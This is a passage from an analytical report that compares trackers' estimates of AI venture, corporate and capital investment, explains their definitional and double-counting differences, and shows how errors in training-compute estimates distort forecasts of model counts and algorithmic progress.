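PitchBook's broad AI total is $44 billion higher than CB Insights', and its overall total is $43 billion higher, so the two firms agree to within about $1 billion outside AI. Unless several differences happen to cancel out, the gap probably comes from which AI deals each firm includes and what value it records for them. PitchBook includes some deals partly funded by debt, which could explain part of the gap.

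The OECD's AI total is higher than CB Insights' mainly because the OECD classifies a larger share of venture investment as AI. Its total for all venture investment is $42 billion lower, but its AI total is $33 billion higher. If AI made up 48% of the OECD's total, as it does in the CB Insights data, the OECD's AI total would be about $206 billion instead of $259 billion.

PitchBook's own two totals differ by $26 billion. The $15 billion for Anthropic accounts for more than half of that gap if the broad worldwide total includes it, as the American one does. The remaining $11 billion or so could plausibly have gone to companies like the crop insurer, which have an AI tag but another main business.

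Stanford HAI's total is the hardest to explain. It is $86 billion above the OECD's, but better coverage of small companies can't be the reason, because it includes fewer deals than PitchBook's narrow total (5,505 against 7,176). Quid's data include 4,464 deals under $50 million and 373 between $50 million and $100 million. If these averaged $10 million and $70 million respectively, they would add up to $71 billion, close to the OECD's $70 billion for deals of that size. Nearly all of the gap would then come from 344 larger deals. Stanford HAI's inclusion of private equity probably accounts for part of it, but working out how much would require a list of the deals.

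Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts AI at just over a quarter of global venture funding in 2025, about half the share in most other sources. It also reports that AI took about half of American venture funding and that American companies received 57% of the world total in the last quarter. Together, those two figures would put American AI companies at about 28% of the world total, leaving almost nothing for AI companies elsewhere. Bain probably uses a much narrower definition of AI than most other sources.

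NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), from the American venture industry's trade association, describes an AI market of roughly $220 billion. This is almost certainly PitchBook's American total of $222.1 billion, since the association publishes its quarterly figures jointly with PitchBook, so it probably isn't independent support for that total.

### Generative AI: $35 billion or $171 billion

The trackers' figures differ most for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code. For 2025, the OECD gives $35.3 billion and Stanford HAI gives $170.9 billion, nearly five times as much. OpenAI's $40 billion round alone exceeds the OECD's figure, so that figure can't include all of it.

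The likely cause is the list of keywords that the OECD uses to identify generative AI companies. It searches company descriptions for terms such as "text generation", "stable diffusion" and "coding assistant", but the 17 terms in its published list don't include "large language model". If Preqin described a company only as a developer of large language models, the OECD could classify it as AI but not as generative AI.

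The OECD's industry categories can also mislead. The OECD classifies Anthropic, xAI and Mistral as "IT infrastructure and hosting", the industry that attracted the most AI investment in 2025, at $109.3 billion. An official who took that figure as investment in data centres and chips would also be counting investment in companies that make chatbots. The classification doesn't by itself explain the low generative AI total, because a company can belong to both that industry and the generative AI group.

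A rough calculation shows how much of the gap comes from classification and how much from different overall totals. Generative AI made up 49.6% of Stanford HAI's private investment total. Applying that share to the OECD's total of $258.7 billion gives $128 billion, which is $93 billion more than the OECD's own generative AI figure. Classification therefore accounts for about $93 billion of the gap, and Stanford HAI's larger total accounts for the remaining $43 billion. CB Insights counted $93.1 billion of investment in developers of large language models in 2025. The match with the $93 billion is a coincidence, but the size of the CB Insights figure suggests that model developers missing from the OECD's generative AI category are a large enough group to explain most of the gap.

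The OECD's series is therefore a poor measure of investment in companies like OpenAI, but it may still be useful for following smaller companies that describe their products as generative AI.

### The American lead over China

Stanford HAI reports that private AI investment in 2025 was 23 times as large in the United States as in China. Other ways of comparing the two countries give very different ratios.

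| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 111 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Venture investment received by AI companies, 2025 (OECD) | $194 billion | $13.9 billion | 14 |
| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 1,953 | 161 | 12 |
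| Venture investment made by each country's investors, 2025 (OECD) | $124 billion | $17.2 billion | 7 |
| Private AI investment, 2013–24 (Stanford HAI) | $471 billion | $119 billion | 4 |
| Venture investment in AI companies, 2012–24 (OECD data, in MUFG) | $598 billion | $276 billion | 2 |

For 2025, Stanford HAI and the OECD report nearly the same investment in Chinese AI companies. Their ratios of American to Chinese investment differ mostly because Stanford HAI counts $92 billion more for American companies. Replacing only its American figure with the OECD's would lower Stanford HAI's ratio from 23 to 16. The ratio can also change a great deal in a year because a few funding rounds make up so much of the American total. Without OpenAI's $40 billion round, Stanford HAI's ratio would have been 20.

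The longer-run figures show the opposite pattern. The OECD's total is 27% higher than Stanford HAI's for the United States, but more than twice as high for China. Self-driving vehicles may be part of the reason, because American and Chinese companies received 94% of the venture investment the OECD counted in that industry between 2012 and 2022.

Country totals also depend on whether deals are sorted by the location of the company or of the investor. When SoftBank, a Japanese company, invests in OpenAI, the money counts as American only if deals are sorted by company. The OECD's figures by investor country are approximate because it divides each deal equally between the investors' countries. If a Japanese investor put $9 billion into a round and an American one put in $1 billion, each country would be credited with $5 billion. Another $36 billion of investment has no identified investor country.

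None of these measures fully covers investment by the Chinese state. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy goals, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment it records for China from 2013 to 2025. The American total since 2013 is nearly 6 times China's private investment, but about 2.4 times the two Chinese figures combined. This combined figure is only a rough guide, because the periods differ and some of the state money may already be in the private figures.

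Adjusting the ratio for a single year is harder. Spread evenly over 24 years, the guidance funds' $184 billion comes to $7.7 billion a year, which would lower the 2025 ratio from 23 to 14. Actual spending in 2025 could have been much higher or lower. China also announced a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other technologies in March 2025. Adding all of it to China's 2025 investment would lower the ratio to about 2, but this would count planned spending as money already spent, and money meant for other technologies as AI investment.

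Databases may also overlook private Chinese companies. In *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data*, Arnold, Boisson and colleagues used machine learning and Chinese-language web data to identify AI companies, confirmed the results by hand and checked whether Crunchbase and the Chinese database Zero2IPO listed them. A company missing from Crunchbase could also be missing from the AI Index, which uses data from Quid, because Quid draws partly on Crunchbase.

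### Late reports and revised totals

Databases keep adding deals long after a year ends. A small company may not announce its funding for months, or an analyst may discover it only when the company raises money again. The OECD warns that Preqin often adds smaller deals later. It also warns against comparing different versions of its data because its machine-learning classification can change, which could alter past totals even without newly found deals. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* also cautions that the firm continually adjusts historical data.

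Successive editions of CB Insights' figures show how large the changes can be. The firm doesn't state the 2024 total or the half-year total in the last column, but both can be calculated from its growth rates.

| Figure | Edition of mid-2025 | Edition of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI funding in 2024 | $104.7 billion | Over $113 billion |
| AI funding in the first half of 2025 | $116.1 billion | About $91 billion |
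| AI deals in the second quarter of 2025 | 1,403 | 1,937 |

The 2024 total had already reached $108 billion in an edition from autumn 2025. Altogether it rose by at least 8%, while the number of deals in the second quarter of 2025 rose by 38%. Late reports therefore seem to affect the number of deals more than the amount invested, as one would expect if most late deals are small. CB Insights may also have broadened its definition of AI, which would have a similar effect.

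These revisions can distort growth rates. CB Insights' $225.8 billion for 2025 is slightly less than double its latest figure for 2024, but 2.2 times the 2024 figure it was publishing in mid-2025. It would be fairer to compare the first published figures for both years, or to wait until the 2025 figure has had as much time for revision as the 2024 figure.

Stanford HAI may be doing something like this for its count of newly funded companies. Its 2025 edition, which MUFG reproduces, gave 2,049 for 2024. The 2026 edition reports 3,499 for 2025, up 70.8%, which implies the same 2,049 for 2024. Either Quid's later additions and removals cancelled out exactly, or Stanford HAI kept the old number. Keeping it would make the growth rate more reliable, but would leave the 2024 count too low if Quid has since found more companies funded that year.

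PitchBook publishes an estimate of the deals it hasn't yet found. Its 2025 total of 16,709 American venture deals of all kinds includes that estimate. AI's 5,793 deals made up 39.4% of the deals PitchBook had recorded, which implies that it had recorded about 14,700. The estimate therefore adds about 2,000 deals, or 14%.

Unless deal counts are adjusted for late reports, the latest quarter can look like a slowdown. CB Insights counted 1,550 AI deals in the fourth quarter of 2025, down 11% from a year earlier, and described deal activity as softening. But the earlier count, about 1,740, included another year of late reports. If late reports raise the newer count by more than 12%, the decline will become an increase. The second-quarter count rose by about 36% in roughly six months.

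## Counting AI investment beyond venture capital

Large technology companies pay for most of their chips and data centres from their own income or with borrowed money, so venture capital totals miss that spending. Broader measures include it but use different definitions of "AI investment", and the OECD notes that no standard definition exists yet.

Some measures count money paid for shares in AI companies, while others count money spent on equipment, software and people. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The OECD working paper *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the spending recorded in the European Union's economic statistics is for AI.

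| Meaning of "AI investment" | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investment | Venture funds' purchases of shares in start-ups | $258.7 billion, world, 2025 (OECD) |
| Private investment | Venture, private equity and similar funding | $344.7 billion, world, 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
| Corporate investment | Private investment plus acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings | $581.7 billion, world, 2025 (Stanford HAI) |
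| Capital expenditure | Large companies' purchases of chips, buildings and other lasting assets, for AI or not | Nearly $500 billion, five companies, 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| National-accounts estimate | A share of a whole economy's spending on software, equipment, research and skills | €257 billion, EU, 2023 (Fonteneau and colleagues) |

Acquisitions, which came to $214.4 billion in 2025, account for most of the difference between private investment ($344.7 billion) and total corporate investment ($581.7 billion). Adding acquisitions to private investment can count the same money twice. In 2025 OpenAI raised $40 billion and bought IO, a hardware start-up, for $6.5 billion. If it had paid with money from that round, the corporate total would include the $6.5 billion once as private investment and again as an acquisition.

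### The OECD's national-accounts method

National accounts are the statistics that governments use to measure the size of an economy. They record investment in software, equipment and research, but they have no separate line for AI. Fonteneau and colleagues get around this in two steps:

1. For each country, they find the total spent on ten items, such as software, computer hardware, research and the pay of computing specialists.
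2. They multiply each item by an "AI intensity coefficient", an estimate of the share that is for AI.

For software and equipment, the coefficient is the number of AI patents divided by the number of patents in information and communication technology (ICT). In Germany it was 20.5%. The paper puts German investment in AI software and databases at €6.1 billion, which implies about €30 billion for software and databases of all kinds. France's AI software figure was higher, at €18.9 billion, only because its statistics record about three times as much software investment; its coefficient was almost the same.

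Adding up all the items and countries gives €257 billion for 2023, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Fonteneau and colleagues calculated the range by raising and lowering each coefficient according to how much it varies between countries. That variation doesn't measure the possible error in the coefficients, so the true figure could easily lie outside the range.

Some of the coefficients are clearly wrong. The paper defines AI patents and ICT patents separately, so a country can have more AI patents than ICT patents. Lithuania did, and its coefficient was 133%. The method therefore gives Lithuania €2.8 billion of AI investment in software and equipment, although it spent only about €2.1 billion on all software and equipment. Slovenia, whose economy is similar in size, had no AI patents, and its estimated total is €69 million, compared with €3.9 billion for Lithuania.

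The pay of AI specialists makes up 39% of the EU total. Fonteneau and colleagues had no count of these specialists, so they estimated one from the number of university places on courses with AI content. For Romania, this treats 57% of computing specialists with degrees as AI specialists. The method probably also counts some salaries twice, because statisticians often value a company's in-house software as a share of its specialists' pay. If a programmer who earns €80,000 spends half the year on in-house AI software, €40,000 could count as software investment and the full €80,000 as investment in skills.

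An older estimate shows how much the total depends on such choices. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also started from national accounts, but put EU investment in AI in 2020 at €12.7 billion to €16 billion. Even if the higher figure had grown by 28% a year, the fastest rate the centre reported, it would have reached only €34 billion in 2023, about an eighth of the new estimate.

The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* calls its method experimental and lists updates for 2024 and 2025 among its next steps. A new international standard for national accounts includes AI systems as an asset for the first time, but Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first official estimates based on it only by 2029 or 2030.

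The same gap exists in American statistics. The method estimates US AI investment in software and equipment at €224 billion for 2023. BEA's official series, *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software* (2026), reached an annual rate of $1,562 billion in early 2026, but it includes ordinary laptops and office software. Data centres are easier to link to AI, but the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* put investment in them at only 1% of private business investment.

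### Is it 2.4 times venture capital?

The OECD's brief on venture capital makes a misleading comparison between "AI-related capital formation" in the EU, which it says could have totalled €294 billion in 2023, and that year's AI venture investment of $123.6 billion. The venture figure covers the whole world, and the OECD got its ratio of about 2.4 by dividing euros by dollars. The €294 billion is also the top of the estimated range, and only about half of the central estimate is capital formation in the national-accounts sense. The rest is mostly pay, along with items such as brands and organisational know-how.

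The table corrects for these problems, using the average 2023 exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro. The last column assumes that EU companies received $7.4 billion, or 6% of the world's AI venture investment, the same share as in 2025.

| EU investment in AI, 2023 | In dollars | Compared with world venture investment | Compared with EU venture investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| €294 billion (top of range) | $318 billion | 2.6 times | 43 times |
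| €257 billion (central estimate) | $278 billion | 2.2 times | 37 times |
| €129 billion (research, software and equipment only) | $139 billion | 1.1 times | 19 times |

The OECD used the comparison to argue that companies' internal spending and public money matter a great deal. A like-for-like comparison supports that argument more strongly than the published comparison does, if the experimental estimate is roughly right.

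### How much capital expenditure is for AI

Capital expenditure figures have a firmer basis because listed companies have to report them. But some companies include finance leases, which in effect let them buy an asset in instalments, and others don't. Epoch AI therefore uses the companies' filings to calculate the total of cash spending and new finance leases.

Estimates of capital spending in 2026 vary widely. In November 2025, Chalfin and Pugh (2025), in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, forecast $602 billion for Epoch AI's five companies, while Epoch AI's extrapolation of past growth gives $770 billion. The investment manager PIMCO puts analysts' consensus at nearly $690 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' October 2026 guidance, excluding Oracle, and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. The guidance is the best of these figures because the four companies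 had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September.

Figures for past years can be wrong too. The AI Index states that Google reported more than $150 billion of capital expenditure in 2025. Introl (2026), a data-centre services company, gives Google's guidance for that year as $91 billion to $93 billion. Fitzgerald's figures imply that Google spent $24 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which also fits an annual total under $100 billion much better than one above $150 billion.

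Companies don't report how much of this spending is for AI, so analysts estimate it, for example by sorting spending by type. MUFG's *Financing the AI Supercycle* (2025) attributes about 75% of the $602 billion forecast, or $450 billion, to AI servers, chips, data centres and equipment, and the rest to traditional cloud computing. But traditional cloud computing also needs servers and data centres, so the split requires judgement.

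The 75% AI share can't hold for every company. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion of capital expenditure, or 65%. (Fitzgerald gives the share as over 73%, which doesn't match those two figures.) Amazon's AI share could reach 75% only if its other businesses, such as retail, also bought a lot of AI equipment.

A narrower approach counts only AI chips, which Introl estimates make up about 40% of Google's spending. A third approach counts all spending above the level before the AI boom as AI spending. Epoch AI finds that spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so this approach would also put AI's share at 75% for 2025. It assumes that ordinary spending hasn't grown, so the AI share rises whenever total spending does.

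Applied to $730 billion, the midpoint of the October guidance, these shares give about $290 billion to $550 billion of AI investment in 2026. Estimates of chip purchases can't fully settle the AI share of capital expenditure, because Epoch AI (2026) uses capital expenditure to adjust its figures for how many Nvidia chips each cloud company bought. Using those figures to calculate the share would be partly circular.

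### Leases, debt and commitments

A company can also lease a data centre instead of buying it. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana belongs mostly to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, according to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Wall Street Journal. The joint venture that owns the site raised about $27 billion by selling bonds. Meta will rent the site for four years from 2029 and can extend the lease to a total of up to 20 years. It has disclosed a commitment of $12.3 billion for the first four years, but under accounting rules the lease doesn't go on Meta's balance sheet until the lease begins.

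If Meta leaves early, it may have to compensate the bondholders. Meta considers this unlikely, so it hasn't recorded a liability for it either. An analyst could put Hyperion at $27 billion, $12.3 billion or nothing, depending on whether the total counts the bonds, Meta's lease commitment or the liabilities on Meta's balance sheet.

The sums involved are large enough to change any total. *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt* (Stanciuc, July 2026) reported that the newspaper Nikkei had counted $1.65 trillion of such debt at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. *No, Big Tech Isn't Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026) reproduced the sum from the companies' filings but found that none of it was debt. Leases that hadn't started made up $821 billion, and commitments to buy goods and construction work made up $829 billion. The companies had another $430 billion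 of actual debt, which they had reported on their balance sheets.

Leung is right about the label, but the commitments still matter to anyone estimating future spending. Some payments are due within a year and others are spread over as long as 30 years, so the total is a poor guide to spending in any one year. When a company receives equipment it has promised to buy, the commitment becomes capital expenditure. Adding this year's commitments to next year's capital expenditure would therefore count some equipment twice.

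The Wall Street Journal's later count covered nine companies and came to about $3 trillion. 董's *AI暗雷！美科技巨头表外负债膨胀至3万亿美元，约为年资本开支的5倍* divides this into $1.2 trillion of leases and $1.9 trillion of purchases. The nine include the chip designers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD, so this total probably also contains some double counting. If Microsoft commits to buying $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia commits to buying $4 billion of parts to make them, the count rises by $14 billion although Microsoft will pay only $10 billion.

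Chip companies have reportedly guaranteed about $70 billion of their customers' financing. A guarantee costs the chip company nothing unless the customer's equipment loses too much value or the customer can't pay, so it doesn't belong in an investment total. Adding the borrowing it backs to capital expenditure would count the same money twice, because a company that sells $1 billion of bonds to buy chips has still bought only $1 billion of chips.

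### Following the same dollar

Suppose an investor buys $1 billion of shares in an AI company. The company spends the money on cloud computing, and the cloud provider spends it on chips.

| Total | What it includes | Amount recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investment | Shares | $1 billion |
| Capital expenditure | Chips | $1 billion |
| Venture investment plus capital expenditure | Shares and chips | $2 billion |
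| Both, plus AI companies' computing bills | Shares, cloud services and chips | $3 billion |
| National-accounts investment | Chips, and possibly cloud services | $1–2 billion |

National accounts do not count the sale of shares, which only changes who owns the company. They record the chips as equipment, and may also include the cloud bill if statisticians treat it as part of the cost of building an AI system. But if the chips were imported, buying them would add nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), because GDP calculations subtract imports. Economists at the US Federal Reserve, quoted by Axios, note that imported equipment makes up a large share of AI investment.

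OpenAI's arrangement with Oracle has a similar structure. In September 2025 OpenAI signed a five-year, $300 billion contract for 4.5 GW of computing capacity, starting in 2027. The contract is part of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre plan, and OpenAI may use money from its $40 billion funding round to pay Oracle. Adding the three figures would give $840 billion and count some of the same money more than once.

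The physical investment behind the $300 billion contract is much smaller. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load, chips and buildings for 4.5 GW would cost about $170 billion, or about $120 billion if the 4.5 GW includes cooling and other overhead. The rest would have to cover electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit. The double counting is hard to spot in annual figures because the same dollar could appear as venture investment in 2025, Oracle's capital expenditure in 2026 and OpenAI's computing bill in 2027.

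In circular financing, a company's suppliers also invest in it. Microsoft and Nvidia, for example, agreed in 2025 to invest $15 billion in Anthropic. If Anthropic spent $5 billion of that on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft used $3 billion of it to buy Nvidia chips, both investors would get some of their money back as revenue. The capital expenditure figure would still be accurate, because Microsoft would have bought $3 billion of chips. But the funding round, the cloud revenue and the chip sales would not be three independent signs of demand for AI, because the suppliers' own money would have funded all three.

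### Announced, committed and spent

Fonteneau and colleagues warn that published figures for AI investment mix money already spent with budgets, soft commitments and political plans that run for several years. In January 2025, Stargate's backers announced plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029. The Oracle contract commits OpenAI to spend $300 billion, mostly after 2027. By September 2026, Oracle had delivered 618 MW at the first campus, in Abilene. That capacity would have cost about $23 billion at Epoch AI's rate per megawatt, which is less than 5% of $500 billion, though work at other sites would raise the share.

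The European Commission launched its InvestAI initiative in February 2025 with the aim of "mobilising" €200 billion, including €20 billion for a fund to build very large computing centres. The €200 billion includes private investment that the Commission hopes to attract, so it isn't a budget. Public funding on record is far smaller. A study by the consultancy Eticas, which Fonteneau and colleagues cite, found that the EU allocated €10 billion to AI projects between 2014 and 2020.

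Company guidance is more reliable than either programme's headline figure, but it is still a forecast. Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion for the year. To reach that range, it would have to spend at least $49 billion in the last quarter, 41% more than in the third. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

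### Rankings and industrial policy

The choice of measure can change a country's rank as well as its total.

| Measure | United States | EU | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investment received by AI companies, 2025 (OECD) | $194 billion | $15.8 billion | $13.8 billion | $13.9 billion |
| Venture investment made by each area's investors, 2025 (OECD) | $124 billion | $14.5 billion | $20.7 billion | $17.2 billion |
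| AI research, software and equipment, 2023 (Fonteneau and colleagues) | €314 billion | €129 billion | €28 billion | – |

The EU ranks second in venture investment received, but last of the four in investment made by its own investors. The United States invests 12 times as much as the EU by the first measure and only 2.4 times as much by the third. Some of that difference arises because the measures cover different years, and American venture investment grew very quickly between 2023 and 2025. Within the EU, Germany leads France by €59 billion to €44 billion on the full OECD measure, but France leads by €25 billion to €22 billion if only research, software and equipment are counted.

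These choices have already affected how the EU judges its own policy. According to the OECD, the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission launched in 2018, aims for at least €20 billion a year in public and private AI investment by 2030. OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* uses the new estimate to conclude that the EU had "largely met" this target in 2023, and adds that the method will provide data for the Commission's planned AI observatory. The European Commission (2026) lists its joint work with the OECD on AI investment among the reports that inform its Apply AI Strategy, a programme to spread the use of AI in industry.

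An estimate of €257 billion would be about 13 times the target. Extending the Joint Research Centre's older estimate to 2023 at the growth rates it reported gives €22 billion to €34 billion, so the EU might also have narrowly met the target by that measure. Venture investment alone, at about €14 billion in 2025, would fall short of it.

The new measure is also too broad to test whether the EU met this target. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate EU investment in AI software and equipment at about €20 billion in 2015, so by their method the EU had reached the target three years before the Commission set it.

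## How the errors carry into forecasts

Forecasters extrapolate from estimates of training compute, for example to predict when the largest AI model will pass 10^27 FLOP. An error in today's estimate then becomes an error in the predicted date.

### From a wrong estimate to a wrong date

Suppose the largest training run takes C FLOP today, and that figure grows by a factor g every year. It will reach a threshold T after ln(T/C) ÷ ln g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. A forecaster whose estimate is b times too high puts b × C into the same formula, so the predicted date is too early by:

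ln b ÷ ln g years

An estimate that is b times too low makes the forecast date too late by the same amount. The table applies the formula to the limits of Epoch AI's confidence labels. It uses 4.5-fold yearly growth first, which is close to Epoch AI's 4.6-fold trend, and then slower growth.

| Error in compute | Date error if compute grows 4.5-fold a year | Date error if it grows 3-fold |
|---|---|---|
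| 1.5× | 3 months | 4 months |
| 3× (limit of "Confident") | 9 months | 12 months |
| 10× (limit of "Likely") | 18 months | 25 months |
| 31× (limit of "Speculative") | 27 months | 38 months |

Random errors in the estimates for individual models partly cancel when a forecaster fits a trend to many models, but not when the forecaster starts from the largest one, because the highest of several uncertain estimates is usually too high. If five models each took 10^26 FLOP to train, and each estimate had a 90% chance of being within a factor of 3, the highest estimate would typically be about twice the true value. That error alone would make the predicted date six months early.

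A bias that multiplies every estimate by the same factor doesn't affect the estimated growth rate. But the bias may grow as developers become more secretive. Suppose estimates were accurate three years ago and are now three times too high. The bias has grown 1.44-fold a year, so true growth of 4.5-fold a year would look like 6.5-fold. A forecaster predicting when compute will reach 1,000 times today's true level would give a date 18 months too early, compared with nine months if the bias had been a constant threefold.

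Missing figures can be even more misleading. In Epoch AI's August table, the highest training compute listed for a 2026 model is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with 5.0 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025. A plot of the largest published figure for each year would therefore show training runs shrinking about fiftyfold.

### How many models will pass a threshold

Regulators care about how many models exceed a compute threshold as well as when the first one does. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, starts from a forecast of the world's AI chips. Kumar and Manning estimate how much of the chips' work will go into training, then use past data to divide it among models of different sizes. In April 2025 they counted about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26. The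 first interval implies an average of 20 to 75 new models above 10^25 FLOP a year, with more each year than the last.

Across the two intervals, raising the threshold tenfold roughly halves the predicted number of models, so overestimating every model's compute tenfold would roughly double it. A 3× overestimate would therefore inflate the 2028 count above 10^25 by about 45%. The effect is much larger when the threshold is close to the compute of the largest models. In April 2025, for example, a tenfold higher threshold reduced the count from 30 to two.

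Epoch AI's model-count tool starts from spending instead of chips. It projects hardware spending for the largest training run, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumes that the computing power used to train other models will be distributed below that of the largest in the pattern seen since 2010. Epoch AI ran the tool in May 2025 with three sets of assumptions.

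| Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| By 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| By 2028 | – | 80 | – |
| By 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI's median would reach roughly 140 models by the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's interval, even though Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats versions built on the same training run as one.

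So far, the tool's median forecast looks too high. It was ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, but four have published estimates above that level. Epoch AI's August 2026 table includes Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, and its 2025 list also included Claude Opus 4. If the three figures in the August table were all four times too high, only Grok 4 would remain above 10^26 FLOP.

The count for 2026 is mostly guesswork. If Anthropic built Mythos Preview and the three Fable models on one training run above 10^26 FLOP, they would count as one model under Epoch AI's rule, but a regulator might count four. With releases from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, the total by 2027 could plausibly be between 10 and 30, and 80 looks far too high.

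Epoch AI tested its method by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. The prediction was off by five models on average across four thresholds, or by 8.5 when the data stopped in 2019. These tests extrapolated from past growth in compute, so they don't show whether the method can predict compute from investment.

Both forecasts depend on which models enter the data, and Kumar and Manning acknowledge such selection effects. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. Epoch AI's projections could therefore be four times too low for thresholds far below the compute of the largest models. 10^23 FLOP was such a threshold in 2025, and 10^25 FLOP will probably be one by 2028.

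#### Counting relative to the largest run

Kumar and Manning also counted models within a factor of 10 of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch AI's tool uses nearly the same definition, but its median rises to only 11 models in 2030, which implies about nine in 2028. Part of the difference may again come from the tool counting only notable models.

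If every estimate is three times too high, the largest run and the cutoff are too high by the same factor, so the relative count doesn't change. But an error in the largest estimate alone moves the cutoff for every model. With Grok 4 as the largest run at 5.0 × 10^26, the cutoff is 5 × 10^25, and GPT-5 counts at 6.6 × 10^25. If Grok 4 really took 10^27, the cutoff would be 10^26 and GPT-5 wouldn't count. Epoch AI gives the Grok 4 figure its least certain label.

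### Algorithmic progress is what remains

Errors in compute estimates also distort estimates of algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability as training methods and data improve. Analysts can't observe this progress directly, so they measure how fast models are improving overall, subtract the part explained by more compute and attribute the rest to better methods.

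Suppose models improve in a year by as much as a 27-fold increase in compute would have improved them with no change in methods. If compute grew 4.5-fold that year, better methods account for the remaining factor of 6. If compute grew only 3-fold, they account for a factor of 9. Overestimating growth in compute therefore leads to underestimating algorithmic progress.

The best-known recent estimate is also about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. For models with known compute, they then used the equation:

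capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, because models in the same family share methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

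Their other results closely match the hypothetical case above. The best capability score rose by 0.55 a year, which at the same k is equivalent to using 26 times as much compute. Dividing that by 6 gives about 4.5-fold growth in compute.

The capability scores require no compute data, and Meta published good data for the Llama models. The weak point is b, because Ho and colleagues need a figure for a leading model's training compute to calculate it, and that figure is often an outside estimate. A constant bias in the estimates changes every b equally and does not affect the trend. But if estimates went from accurate to three times too high over two years, the bias grew 1.73-fold a year, and the true rate of algorithmic progress would be about 10-fold a year instead of 6-fold. Anthropic's December disclosure suggests an error in this direction, at least for Claude. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish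 also credits better algorithms with much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The choice of Llama family affects the estimate of progress more than bias in the compute figures does. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold progress a year, the original Llama 5-fold and Llama 3.1 20-fold. Compute bias would have to grow fivefold every year to make as much difference. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, and they put the overall range at 1- to 50-fold.

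Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the period they cover. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its capability index, which uses the same approach, rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In Ho and colleagues' version, they rose by 0.352 a year before the break and 0.689 after it. At their average k, those gains match the effect of multiplying compute by 8 and by 60 each year. If compute grew 4.5-fold a year throughout, algorithmic progress jumped from about 1.8-fold to 13-fold a year. Some of that jump may come from the extra computation reasoning models use while answering, not from better training.

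Other estimates agree less than they appear to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three: Epoch AI's earlier finding that the required compute halves every eight months (2.8-fold a year), a guess of about 4-fold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a study that found about 3-fold but measured something different, because it used falling prices for using open models. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a contributor's estimate that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, which would be about 7-fold or 14-fold if total progress is 27-fold.

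Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes such wide uncertainty to limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. One assumption is that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that is equivalent to doubling compute at 10^15 FLOP but to multiplying it by 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP. A developer who adopted it would gain very little without also building larger models. There would then be no single correct way to divide the gain between compute and methods, even if the compute figures were perfectly accurate.

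### What moves a scaling forecast most

Epoch AI's model-count tool contains a forecast of the largest training run, which makes it possible to compare the effects of its inputs:

largest run = spending on hardware × speed per dollar × length of run

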